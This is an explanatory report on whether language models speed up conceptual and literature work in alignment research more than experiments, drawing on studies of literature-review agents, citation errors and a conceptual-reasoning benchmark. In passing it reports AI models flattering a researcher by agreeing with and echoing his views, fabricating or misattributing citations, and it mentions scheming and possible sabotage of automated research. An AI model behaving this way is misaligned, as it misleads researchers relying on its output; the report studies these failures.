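# Whether language models speed up conceptual and literature work more than experiments

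## The claim and what it would take to test it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now do part of this research. They summarise papers, raise objections to arguments and write code. A model given tools and many steps to work in, called a research agent, can also plan experiments, run them and interpret the results. How much faster the field moves depends on which parts of the work speed up. Most people who forecast how AI research will be automated expect coding and experiments to come first. A minority holds that models already help most with reading, criticising and drafting arguments, while experiments stay slow for reasons that a more capable model does little to remove.

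### One project, stage by stage

In 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that language models become notably misaligned after fine-tuning, or further training, on a narrow set of examples of insecure code. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the result as an example of empirical alignment research. Suppose a small team wants to know why this misalignment happens.

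The team starts with literature work, which means finding, reading, comparing and summarising what others have written. They look for earlier findings about fine-tuning and check whether anyone has already answered the question.

Next, the team frames the question. Before it can measure anything, it has to decide whether a model that gives dangerous medical advice is misaligned or merely careless. Then the members argue about explanations. The model may have picked up the general character of someone who harms users, with insecure code as just one result, or the damage may be a side effect of the fine-tuning method. They work out what each explanation predicts and look for cases where the predictions differ. Framing and arguing are conceptual work, which is research that advances mainly by argument, definition and distinction, with little or no direct test by experiment or proof.

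The rest is empirical work, which consists of building, running and analysing experiments, here mostly on AI models. The team chooses the models, control data and number of repetitions for a comparison, writes the training scripts and the grader, runs the fine-tuning on rented chips, and analyses the answers to see whether a difference is more than noise.

The arguing stage can be called conceptual even though an experiment will test the argument a few weeks later. Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the methods available for evaluating it, not the mental skills that went into it, so Einstein's relativity does not qualify, because predictions and mathematics could check it. The classification depends on whether a test can inform the judgement when somebody has to make it. When the team decides which explanation to test on its chips, it has no results yet and must go by argument. Other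 alignment research stays in that position for years. Carlsmith's examples include Bostrom's early case for worrying about alignment, from 2014, and attempts to formalise what an agent is.

A single project can include both conceptual and empirical work, and so can one person's working week. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) draws a similar distinction, using "applied" for roughly what this report calls empirical. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for theoretical alignment work, asked where software experiments on unorthodox foundations would fall. The reply was that the categories apply to research rather than to researchers, so the experiments are applied and the rest of the work is conceptual.

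### Who holds which view

The majority reasons that developers train models with abundant data and reliable feedback, and that this feedback is easy to get from code because it either runs or fails. Arguments provide very little such feedback, so models learn to argue less well than they learn to code, and people have trouble checking the arguments models produce.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the first half of this reason, which is that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by comparing human fields. He observes that experts in biology or physics reach consensus fairly often, whereas philosophers and futurists go on disagreeing, and he considers "humans think about it" a weak way of evaluating anything. He therefore expects empirical alignment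 research to be easier to automate than conceptual research, and hopes that it will then help to automate the conceptual part.

David Demitri Africa tentatively estimates that automation of well-scoped theoretical work may trail that of empirical machine learning by 6 to 12 months. When he wrote, models had saturated one standard coding benchmark but scored only around half on a harder one and on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, though such scores date quickly. His estimate covers mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a proof can settle a question, so it is little guide to how far behind work without proofs might be.

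The most direct personal report on the majority's side comes from Abram Demski, who works at the mathematical-philosophical end of AI safety. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, from April 2024, he found models useful for programming and nearly useless for his own subject. When the code was bad, he could keep pointing out the faults until it worked. In philosophy, the model agreed with whatever he said and repeated his points back to him, and when it did attempt structured reasoning, it was usually wrong. Most of this was with versions of Claude older than Claude 3, so it is out of date. In a footnote that is still relevant, he observes that models help beginners more than experts, and that he may simply be a worse programmer than he is a safety researcher. Any comparison of the two kinds of work that relies on asking people where AI helps them will have the same problem, because their answers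 may reflect how skilled they are at each.

The minority view has no known canonical defence. The nearest thing is an aside by Carlsmith in an essay that mostly leans the other way. He finds frontier models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and helpful as thought partners on conceptual questions. He adds that conceptual research could turn out to be easier to automate because feedback on it doesn't have to wait for a real-world experiment. He doesn't develop this point, and evaluation failures still worry him most in conceptual research.

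*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, also partly supports the minority view. It disputes the assumption that alignment research is limited mainly by AI capability and will speed up as capability grows. This is consistent with the minority's view that experiments will stay slow however capable models become. But it is equally consistent with conceptual work staying slow, so it can't show whether models speed up one more than the other.

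### Three readings of the claim

People can mean at least three things when they say that models help with conceptual work. They can mean simply that models help with it, that models help with it more than with experiments, or that the help comes in the stages before the first experiment.

Invented figures for the insecure-code project show how these come apart.

| Stage | Kind of work | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
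|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Literature | 2 | 1 |
| Framing and arguing | Conceptual | 1 | 0.5 |
| Designing | Empirical | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | Empirical | 4 | 1 |
| Running | Empirical | 3 | 3 |
| Analysing | Empirical | 1 | 1 |
| Whole project | | 12 | 7.5 |

The absolute reading is true here, since framing and arguing take half as long. The comparative reading is also true if one compares whole kinds of work, because literature and conceptual work together fall from 3 weeks to 1.5, a factor of 2, while empirical work falls from 9 weeks to 6, a factor of 1.5. It is false if one counts weeks saved, since the empirical stages account for 3 of the 4.5, or if one looks for the single task with the largest speedup, since that is coding, which got four times faster.

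Now suppose that better-designed experiments also halve the time spent on running and analysing. Empirical work then takes 4 weeks, a speedup of 2.25 times, and the comparative reading becomes false by every measure. The conceptual stages are unchanged, so the absolute reading is as true as before.

The temporal reading gives the weakest support for the minority view, because coding also comes before the first experiment. In the table, all of the time saved comes before the first experiment, but two thirds of it is from coding. Conceptual help can also come after an experiment. For example, if two measures of misalignment give conflicting results, a model might find that one of them rests on a false assumption.

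The running stage takes three weeks in both columns of the table. It is a limiting stage, meaning that AI does not shorten it, so it limits how much the whole project can speed up. Because the project originally took twelve weeks, it can become at most four times faster, even if every other stage takes no time.

### The argument as premises

The comparative reading is the one in dispute, and the case for it runs roughly as follows.

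1. Models bring large gains in literature work.
2. They bring large gains in criticising arguments.
3. They bring large gains in drafting arguments and proposals.
4. Compute, the supply of chips and chip time, limits how fast experiments can go.
5. Debugging and infrastructure limit them further.
6. Therefore models speed up conceptual and literature work more than empirical work.

Premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the conclusion still false, because they establish only the absolute reading. For the comparison to hold, the gains in conceptual and literature work must also be larger than whatever gain in coding remains after accounting for premises 4 and 5.

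Interviews with AI researchers support premise 4. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked researchers to imagine abundant cognitive labour, and most named the runtime of experiments as the main constraint on further acceleration. One said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for compute. But they were talking about research that makes AI more capable. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need much less compute, so the premise may be weaker for alignment, the field where the minority wants to apply it.

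Premise 5 describes the skill of research agents at a given date, so unlike premise 4 it may stop being true as models improve. A model can learn to debug, but it can't create more chips. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports on four attempts at autonomous research in which the systems struggled to get from a hypothesis to a working implementation. In one failure, a system went on to test its hypothesis although its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison meaningless. This evidence supports premise 5 but also weakens the minority's case. Plans that overlooked conceptual hurdles and a missing sense of what makes a test valid look like failures of judgement, which the minority thinks models are already good at.

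The list also omits the premise that the text models help to produce counts as conceptual progress, meaning a lasting gain in understanding that changes what informed people conclude or do. In empirical work a failed run can expose a bad idea, but a bad argument may read just as well as a good one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) introduces the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" for a task that has no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It argues that alignment research contains many such tasks, and that automating them will leave systematic errors undetected even if no model is trying to sabotage the work. A researcher who feels twice as fast could therefore be right about the speed but wrong about whether the arguments are good. So the majority's reason for doubting that models do conceptual work well is also a reason to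 doubt the people who say that they do.

### Faster is not the same as more valuable

Speed uplift is how many times faster a person does a given task with AI than without it. Value uplift is how many times more valuable that person's total output is with AI. The two differ because people change what they do once some tasks take less time.

In a May 2026 note on task substitution, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (bundles of code changes for others to review). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer, who still spends four hours on each type of work, finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

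- The old list of tasks now takes six hours where it used to take eight, a gain of 33%.
- The new list would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies somewhere between. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or 41%.

The three measures differ more as the speed-up on the task grows. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, they put the speed-up for the whole day at 67%, 200% and 124%, or 1.7×, 3× and 2.2×. The order of the three measures assumes that people know where AI helps them and allocate their time accordingly, and METR concedes that it could reverse in practice.

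A count of output has the same weakness. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), writing for METR, warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the total output of a researcher at Anthropic. Some of his colleagues disagree with this inference, which assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If he is roughly right, the minority's claim will be hard to establish.

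Literature work seems especially prone to inflated speed figures. A model can summarise forty papers in minutes, a job that might take two weeks by hand, but without the model nobody on the team would have read them. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that adds little value and that people take on only because AI has made it easy. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher builds quickly and doesn't much need. The median respondent in that survey reported a threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value.

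A speed measure can also understate the value of criticism. Suppose a model objects, before the team has run anything, that both explanations of the insecure-code result predict the same outcome in the planned experiment. If the objection is correct, it saves the team three weeks of running the experiment, but a speed measure would count only the afternoon of argument it saved.

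## Finding, reading and summarising the literature

The minority's first premise, that models bring large gains in literature work, should be the easiest to test, because a reader can open a citation and see whether it supports the sentence it follows. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of systems released up to April 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues judged literature review to be one of the fastest-maturing parts of AI-assisted research because it is more grounded in sources and easier to verify than generating ideas. The majority would explain this the same way, since they expect models to do well at whatever people can check. The premise could therefore be true without telling us much about other conceptual work, where there is less to check against.

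### From a question to a cited answer

A language model without a search tool writes a literature review from memory, and older models invented most of the references. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o for cited answers and found that 79% of the papers it listed in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist. Their system, also called OpenScholar, searches the literature before it writes. Its 2024 models are now outdated, but later systems follow much the same steps.

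Suppose the insecure-code team asks whether fine-tuning on narrow data changes how a model behaves elsewhere. OpenScholar first uses a model to turn the question into short keywords, a step called query expansion, because scholarly search engines work poorly with long questions. If every keyword contains "misalignment", the search may miss a paper in which the same effect is called "safety degradation".

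OpenScholar then collects candidate passages from three places. The first is its own store of 45 million open-access papers, split into blocks of 250 words. A program represents each block as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and picks the 100 blocks closest to the question. OpenScholar then adds the ten most-cited papers for each keyword from the search engine Semantic Scholar, and ten results from a web search restricted to academic sites. A source missing from all three places cannot appear in the answer, and a paywalled paper contributes at most its abstract.

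This can produce a thousand passages, which then have to be reranked. Another model takes the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance, which is slower than comparing lists of numbers but more accurate. OpenScholar also raises the scores of passages from highly cited papers and keeps at most three passages per paper. Good but little-cited work can be lost at this step, and expert judges complained that some of the suggested papers were outdated or unrepresentative. But when Asai and colleagues removed reranking from the version built on GPT-4o, citation accuracy fell from 39.5 to 22.9 out of 100.

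Only the ten best passages reach the model that writes the answer. Giving it more does not always help. A small model without special training did better with ten passages than with five, but got worse with more than ten. Because the answering model receives passages rather than whole papers, it may also miss a caveat that comes three pages after the result.

The model then drafts an answer with a citation for each passage it uses, writes up to three comments on its own draft, and revises, searching again if a comment identifies a gap. Drafting can introduce claims that go further than the source, or combine findings from two papers into one that neither reported. Revision can also make an answer worse. While preparing training data, Asai and colleagues had a model compare first and final drafts, and it chose the first about 20% of the time.

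In the last step, the model adds missing citations to statements that need support. This means some claims are written before a source is found for them. The model searches only the passages it has already retrieved, so this step can't turn up contradicting evidence elsewhere in the literature.

OpenScholar's smaller version listed no invented papers in the test that GPT-4o did so badly on, because it cites only passages it has retrieved. *Now in Nature* (2026), a statement from Ai2, which built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, describes a successor that searches in several rounds and writes longer reports. Such systems are called deep-research agents. Many of them divide the work among several models, some of which search and take notes while another, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Each handover between models can lose a citation or distort a finding.

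### Recall, faithfulness and synthesis

A literature review can fail in at least three ways. It can miss relevant work (poor recall). It can make claims that don't match the sources cited for them (unfaithfulness). Or it can fail to show how the works relate, where they conflict and what nobody has yet done (poor synthesis). A review could cite every relevant paper on fine-tuning and describe each one correctly without showing that two of them disagree.

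These failures do not always occur together. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source deep-research systems that led a public leaderboard in May 2026. Two of them, TrajectoryKit and MS-Agent, scored about the same on a standard measure of report quality, but the cited sources supported only 7.1% of TrajectoryKit's claims, against 28.5% of MS-Agent's. The field calls this percentage "citation recall", although it measures faithfulness to the cited sources rather than how much of the literature a system found.

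### Comparisons with reviews by experts

The most favourable comparison comes from Asai and colleagues, who used part of ScholarQABench, the benchmark they built alongside OpenScholar. Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine and answered them with citations. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models, and spent an average of 56 minutes on each question. Sixteen experts, twelve of whom had also written answers, then compared the human answer to each question with a machine's. Nobody judged answers to their own questions.

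| System | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

In the version *Nature* published in 2026, the machine answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the model, while the experts' averaged 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*. But length can't fully explain the judges' preference, because when Asai and colleagues cut the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words for 50 of the questions, the judges still preferred them or called a tie 75% of the time.

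A more serious limitation is that judges spent about five minutes on each comparison. That was long enough to notice that an answer covered more material, which was the reason they gave most often, but too short to check it against a dozen papers. The result is therefore good evidence about breadth but weaker evidence about faithfulness.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite result in a later comparison, *LitReview Arena*. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The judges saw two anonymous literature reviews side by side and chose the better one on five criteria, making about 3,000 judgments. Excluding ties and cases where both drafts were bad, machine drafts beat human ones as a starting point for research in 208 of 904 comparisons (23.0%). The systems, the newest from late 2025, included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5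 and the deep-research agents of OpenAI and Perplexity.

Zhao and colleagues turned the votes into chess-style ratings. On the usual scale, a player *d* points behind should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of games, with ties counted as half a win. Applying this formula to their published ratings gives a rough idea of how GPT-5.2, the best model overall, would do against a human draft.

| Criterion | Points behind humans | Implied share of wins | Agreement between experts |
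|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 155 | 29% | 83% |
| Support for claims | 29 | 46% | 56% |
| Structure | 180 | 26% | 64% |
| Suggestions for research | 249 | 19% | 56% |
| Overall usefulness | 220 | 22% | 86% |

GPT-5.2's drafts come close to the human drafts in supporting their claims but are far behind in organising the field and identifying gaps in it. However, the experts agreed with each other only 56% of the time about support for claims, so the scores on that measure may be close partly because the experts couldn't tell the difference.

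The weakness in structure may not last. On a subset of the topics, Zhao and colleagues also tested Open Deep Research, which they class as specialised for this kind of work. It was only 12 points behind the human drafts on structure, which implies winning about 48% of contests, and 80 points behind overall, which implies winning about 39%.

The human baseline probably explains much of why machines won the earlier comparison but lost the later one, which used better models. OpenScholar was compared with experts who spent an hour on a specific question. The topics in *LitReview Arena* came from published surveys with more than 50 citations each, and Zhao and colleagues don't describe who wrote the human drafts or how long they took. If those drafts are anything like the surveys, the machines were competing with months of specialist work. Both results could then be right, since a system could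 do better than an expert working for an hour and worse than one working for months.

Using models as judges would make such comparisons cheaper, but it can reverse the result. When Zhao and colleagues gave 500 of the contests to Qwen3-235B, it rated the human drafts at 310 and GPT-5.2 at 2,490 for overall usefulness. Its ranking of the systems correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.47, compared with 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both stronger judges. High scores for quality from a model are therefore weak evidence of good synthesis unless someone has compared that model's judgments with experts'.

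### Invented, misattributed and missed sources

Search has made invented sources much rarer but hasn't eliminated them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten commercial systems from 2024 and 2025 cited. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links were dead, and 3% to 13% were dead and had no saved copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The researchers took this to mean the links were invented, which is approximate because the archive has missed some real pages.

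Deep-research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that run a single search. The agents' higher rate is largely due to one product. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than the single-search models, so more searching doesn't necessarily lead to more invented links.

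Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

Misattribution of that kind is far more common. The best of the three systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, Nvidia's AI-Q, cited sources that supported 58.7% of the claims needing a citation. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, meaning claims that the material given to the model didn't fully support. In the rest, the material supported the claim, but the citation was missing, incomplete or had been lost earlier. Only about 11% of MS-Agent's errors were hallucinations, but some of its reports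 cited the system's internal notes instead of the documents behind them. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. It often attached a precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced where the mistakes began. Models that summarised one document at a time were mostly reliable, with mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences for MS-Agent and 14.9% for TrajectoryKit. When a model in AI-Q summarised all the documents returned by a search, 62.0% of sampled sentences had mistakes, rising to 70.8% in the notes that combined several searches. These figures cover 20 general research questions, and another model marked the sentences, agreeing with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. The figures are imprecise, but marking errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. It would be sensible for the insecure-code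 team to trust a summary of one paper more than a paragraph about what six papers show together.

One remedy is to give the writing model the original passages instead of the notes. When Hirsch and colleagues tried this with AI-Q on 50 questions, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

Missed sources are harder to count, since someone has to decide what a system should have found. *TaxoBench* (2026) used the papers that experts had cited in their own surveys. The best of seven deep-research agents, running OpenAI's o3, found 20.92% of them. Three newer agents found at most 25.14%, mainly by listing more papers, so a smaller share of the papers they listed were ones the experts had cited. This measure is harsh because surveys often cite generously, a second expert would have chosen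 a somewhat different list, and a report can be useful without being exhaustive. But even if half the missing papers were unimportant, the best of these agents would still have missed more of the important ones than it found.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney ran thousands of GPT-5 queries on problems the site listed as open. They found published solutions to ten of them and partial results on eleven more. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems.

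Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that the solutions had come from the literature.

The search was useful because it found papers that the catalogue's knowledgeable maintainer and interested public had all overlooked. One problem, number 339, had been solved about twenty years earlier. Such papers are hard to find because their authors may use different notation or prove the result on the way to something else. Finding one means that nobody needs to spend months proving a theorem that is already in print. A mathematician can read each paper the model suggests and check that it answers the question. If nine suggestions out of ten are wrong, the mathematician wastes some time reading.

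The literature search was also mistaken for a discovery. "GPT-5 found a solution" can mean that it proved something or that it located somebody else's proof, and the announcement presented a proof it had located as one it had produced. The episode shows how easily a reader who doesn't know the literature can take an old result for a new one when the model's output doesn't make the source clear. It isn't evidence about whether models could prove new theorems then or can now.

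The error was relatively easy to catch in mathematics because each problem had a precise statement and Bloom knew exactly what his own label meant. Conceptual alignment research has no comparable list of problems. If a model offers the insecure-code team a distinction between two kinds of misalignment, it may have adapted the distinction from a 2019 forum post, with or without citing the post. The team might then credit the model with an original idea when it had done literature work.

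### Searching the alignment literature

Much of the alignment literature consists of essays, company blogs and posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. OpenScholar would be poorly suited to searching this literature because its store contains academic papers, its web search covers academic sites, and two of its steps favour highly cited work. Forum posts rarely collect many citations in scholarly databases. Deep-research agents search the open web and can find the posts, but an agent that reads only the main text will miss the comments, which may contain the best objection.

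The field's terms are also unstable. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith used "scheming" for AI systems pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later, and noted that others called this "deceptive alignment". Psychologists call it a "jangle" fallacy to treat one thing as two because it has two names, and a "jingle" fallacy to treat two things as one because they share a name. *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) describes how researchers used language models to compare the wording of thousands of questionnaire items with hundreds of psychological constructs. The comparison flagged labels that didn't fit their items, and in one demonstration it reduced a set of personality constructs by about 75%.

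A similar map could help an alignment researcher find older work under another name. But psychologists can compare questionnaire items as well as labels, and their data can show whether two scales measure the same thing. Two essays on "corrigibility" may differ in an assumption that neither states. Wulff and Mata caution that conceptual differences often persist after a model has found a link, and that researchers must still do the interpreting. A review that treats two senses of a word as one could summarise each source accurately and still misrepresent the debate.

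This mistake would be easier to catch if reviews stated their scope and assumptions, but current agents tend not to state them. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, gave deep-research systems particularly low scores for specifying their scope. It also found that they did better on AI than on history or physics, which is mildly encouraging for alignment.

The archive's small size has mixed effects. An agent can search more of it, and a specialist can check the result from memory. But a specialist who has already read most of it has less to gain than a biologist facing millions of papers, so the benefit should go mainly to newcomers and people moving between subfields. A model answering from memory is also more likely to invent citations on obscure topics. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an earlier finding that GPT-4o fabricated 28% to 29% of its citations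 on less familiar mental disorders and 6% on major depression. An alignment question that only a dozen posts discuss may be more like the less familiar disorders. All of this is inference from other fields, as none of these tests reports separate results for alignment.

### How far the premise stands

The premise is about gains to researchers, but none of these tests timed a researcher who used a system and then checked its work. The time saved probably depends on the size of the job. If a report makes 60 cited claims and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes three hours. That is very little compared with two weeks of reading, but it is longer than the 56 minutes an expert spent on a ScholarQABench question by hand. Researchers who skip the checking will be faster either way, but they risk relying on claims that the cited sources don't support.

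Checking citations also doesn't reveal the papers a system has missed. The insecure-code team searches the literature both to find useful earlier results and to learn whether anyone has already answered its question. A model can help greatly with the first task even if its recall is poor, because every good paper it finds is a gain. Some theorists use models mainly in this way, as a better search engine. For the second task, a single paper can show that the question has been answered, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. If an agent recovers only a quarter of the experts' papers, its failure to find an answer is very little evidence that none exists.

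The premise is well supported for finding candidate sources and summarising them one at a time. It has much less support for reviews that must be complete or explain how a field fits together, although specialised systems seem to be getting better at the latter. In the invented twelve-week project, reading took two weeks, so even removing all of it would make the project only 1.2 times faster. A larger speedup would have to come from how the reading changes the rest of the project, for instance by turning up a paper that makes three weeks of experiments unnecessary.

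## Judging and criticising arguments

The minority's second premise, that models bring large gains in criticising arguments, is harder to test than the first. Readers can check a citation by opening the source, but they have to think an objection through and may still be unsure about it. The most direct attempt at a test is the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the AI safety group Redwood Research built with Anthropic and released in August 2026. Cooper and colleagues, who developed it, can't mark a model's conclusions about free will or AI risk because there is no agreed list of right answers, so their main test concerns how good a single objection to a single argument is.

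People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how strong an objection to a particular argument is. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most overall welfare. Some critics object that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of welfare. Whatever one thinks of utilitarianism, this objection hardly matters to someone who defended it only for finite cases.

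### Rating an objection

The main test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contains 560 position texts on subjects such as decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, along with 1,461 critiques that argue against these positions. Experts gave the critiques 2,140 ratings, and a model scores well if its own ratings resemble theirs.

A full rating of a critique has seven numbers between 0 and 1. Centrality measures how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Suppose that, under some position, X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely to be true, and either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that completely refutes X lowers Z to 50%, a drop of one third, so its strength is 1 and its centrality is about 0.33. The product of the two is the share of a reader's confidence that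 the critique should remove. Four more numbers cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and the last is an overall rating.

One position text contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who rejects morality altogether could accept it. Another critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim, namely that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

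Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9 and praised it for spotting a hidden "ought". Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. A hurried human could make the same mistake, because both critiques object to a hidden "ought" in the argument and only its alleged location differs.

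### Consistency and decision theory

The second test, ACCoRD, measures whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. Let A be the claim that most kinds of fine-tuning on harmful examples cause broad misalignment, and B the claim that a change in the model's general character is responsible. Suppose one copy of a model gives A a probability of 0.3, and another copy, asked separately, gives "A and B" a probability of 0.4. These answers conflict because "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone.

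Because of this mistake, the model would lose money in every case if it had to bet on its answers. It would sell for $0.30 a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and buy for $0.40 a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true. If both claims are true, the two payments cancel out, and if A is false, neither ticket pays, so the model loses $0.10 either way. If A is true and B is false, it also owes $1 and loses $1.10.

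A model can avoid this kind of inconsistency by answering 0.5 to everything, so consistency doesn't prove good judgement. Inconsistency is more informative, and Cooper and colleagues treat it as a sign that one can't by default trust the model's reasoning on those questions. ACCoRD has close to 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types, all written by models. The index counts only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves.

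DTBench, the third test, covers decisions that involve accurate predictions of one's own behaviour. The classic case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000 in an open box, and has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave the open one alone. Decision theorists disagree about whether to take both boxes, but they can agree on much else. For example, if the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take only the closed box win $900,000 on average and people who take both win $101,000. The test has 407 scored multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers. Another 130 questions, about what a model would recommend, don't count towards the score. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right.

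### What a score of 73.6 means

The index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and the other two tests 20% each. On each scale, 0 corresponds to random guessing. Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would not score lower for it.

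Even an ideal judge wouldn't get 100 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings contain unpredictable error. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that the best achievable score is about 85. If the errors are unrelated to the quality of the critiques, a correlation of 0.85 means that about 72% of the variation in the ratings (0.85 squared) reflects quality. A perfect model can get about 100 on the other two tests, so the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

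On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Even full marks on ACCoRD and DTBench would contribute only 40 of those points, so its LMCA score must be at least 56. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027.

DTBench is already close to its ceiling, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the questions correctly. This fits the majority's view that models do best where answers can be checked, as does a 2025 result from Cooper and colleagues. Developers had made rapid progress in mathematics and coding by training some models to reason at length before answering, and Cooper and colleagues tested whether this also helped on LMCA. For each pair of critiques of the same position, a model that preferred the worse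 critique was given an error equal to the difference between the experts' ratings. Preferring a critique rated 0.43 to one rated 0.45, for example, is an error of only 0.02. The average error over all pairs was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for GPT-5, then the best model. Extra reasoning reduced the error slightly for Claude Opus 4.1, from 0.090 to 0.086, but increased it for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

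However, the steady rise of the index shows that models are improving at conceptual judgement. It can't show whether they are improving faster at this than at coding, because no coding test uses the same scale and a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours saved.

### How far the experts agree

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques (46%) have more than one. A high LMCA score therefore means mainly that a model agrees with Cooper, and how informative the score is depends on whether other competent people agree with her.

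The evidence on this comes from an earlier version of the dataset, which had 951 critiques. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two raters as a weighted average of the differences between their ratings, with half the weight on the overall rating. A distance of 0 means that the ratings match exactly.

| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
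|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The human raters were 22% to 33% closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. That gap isn't large, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

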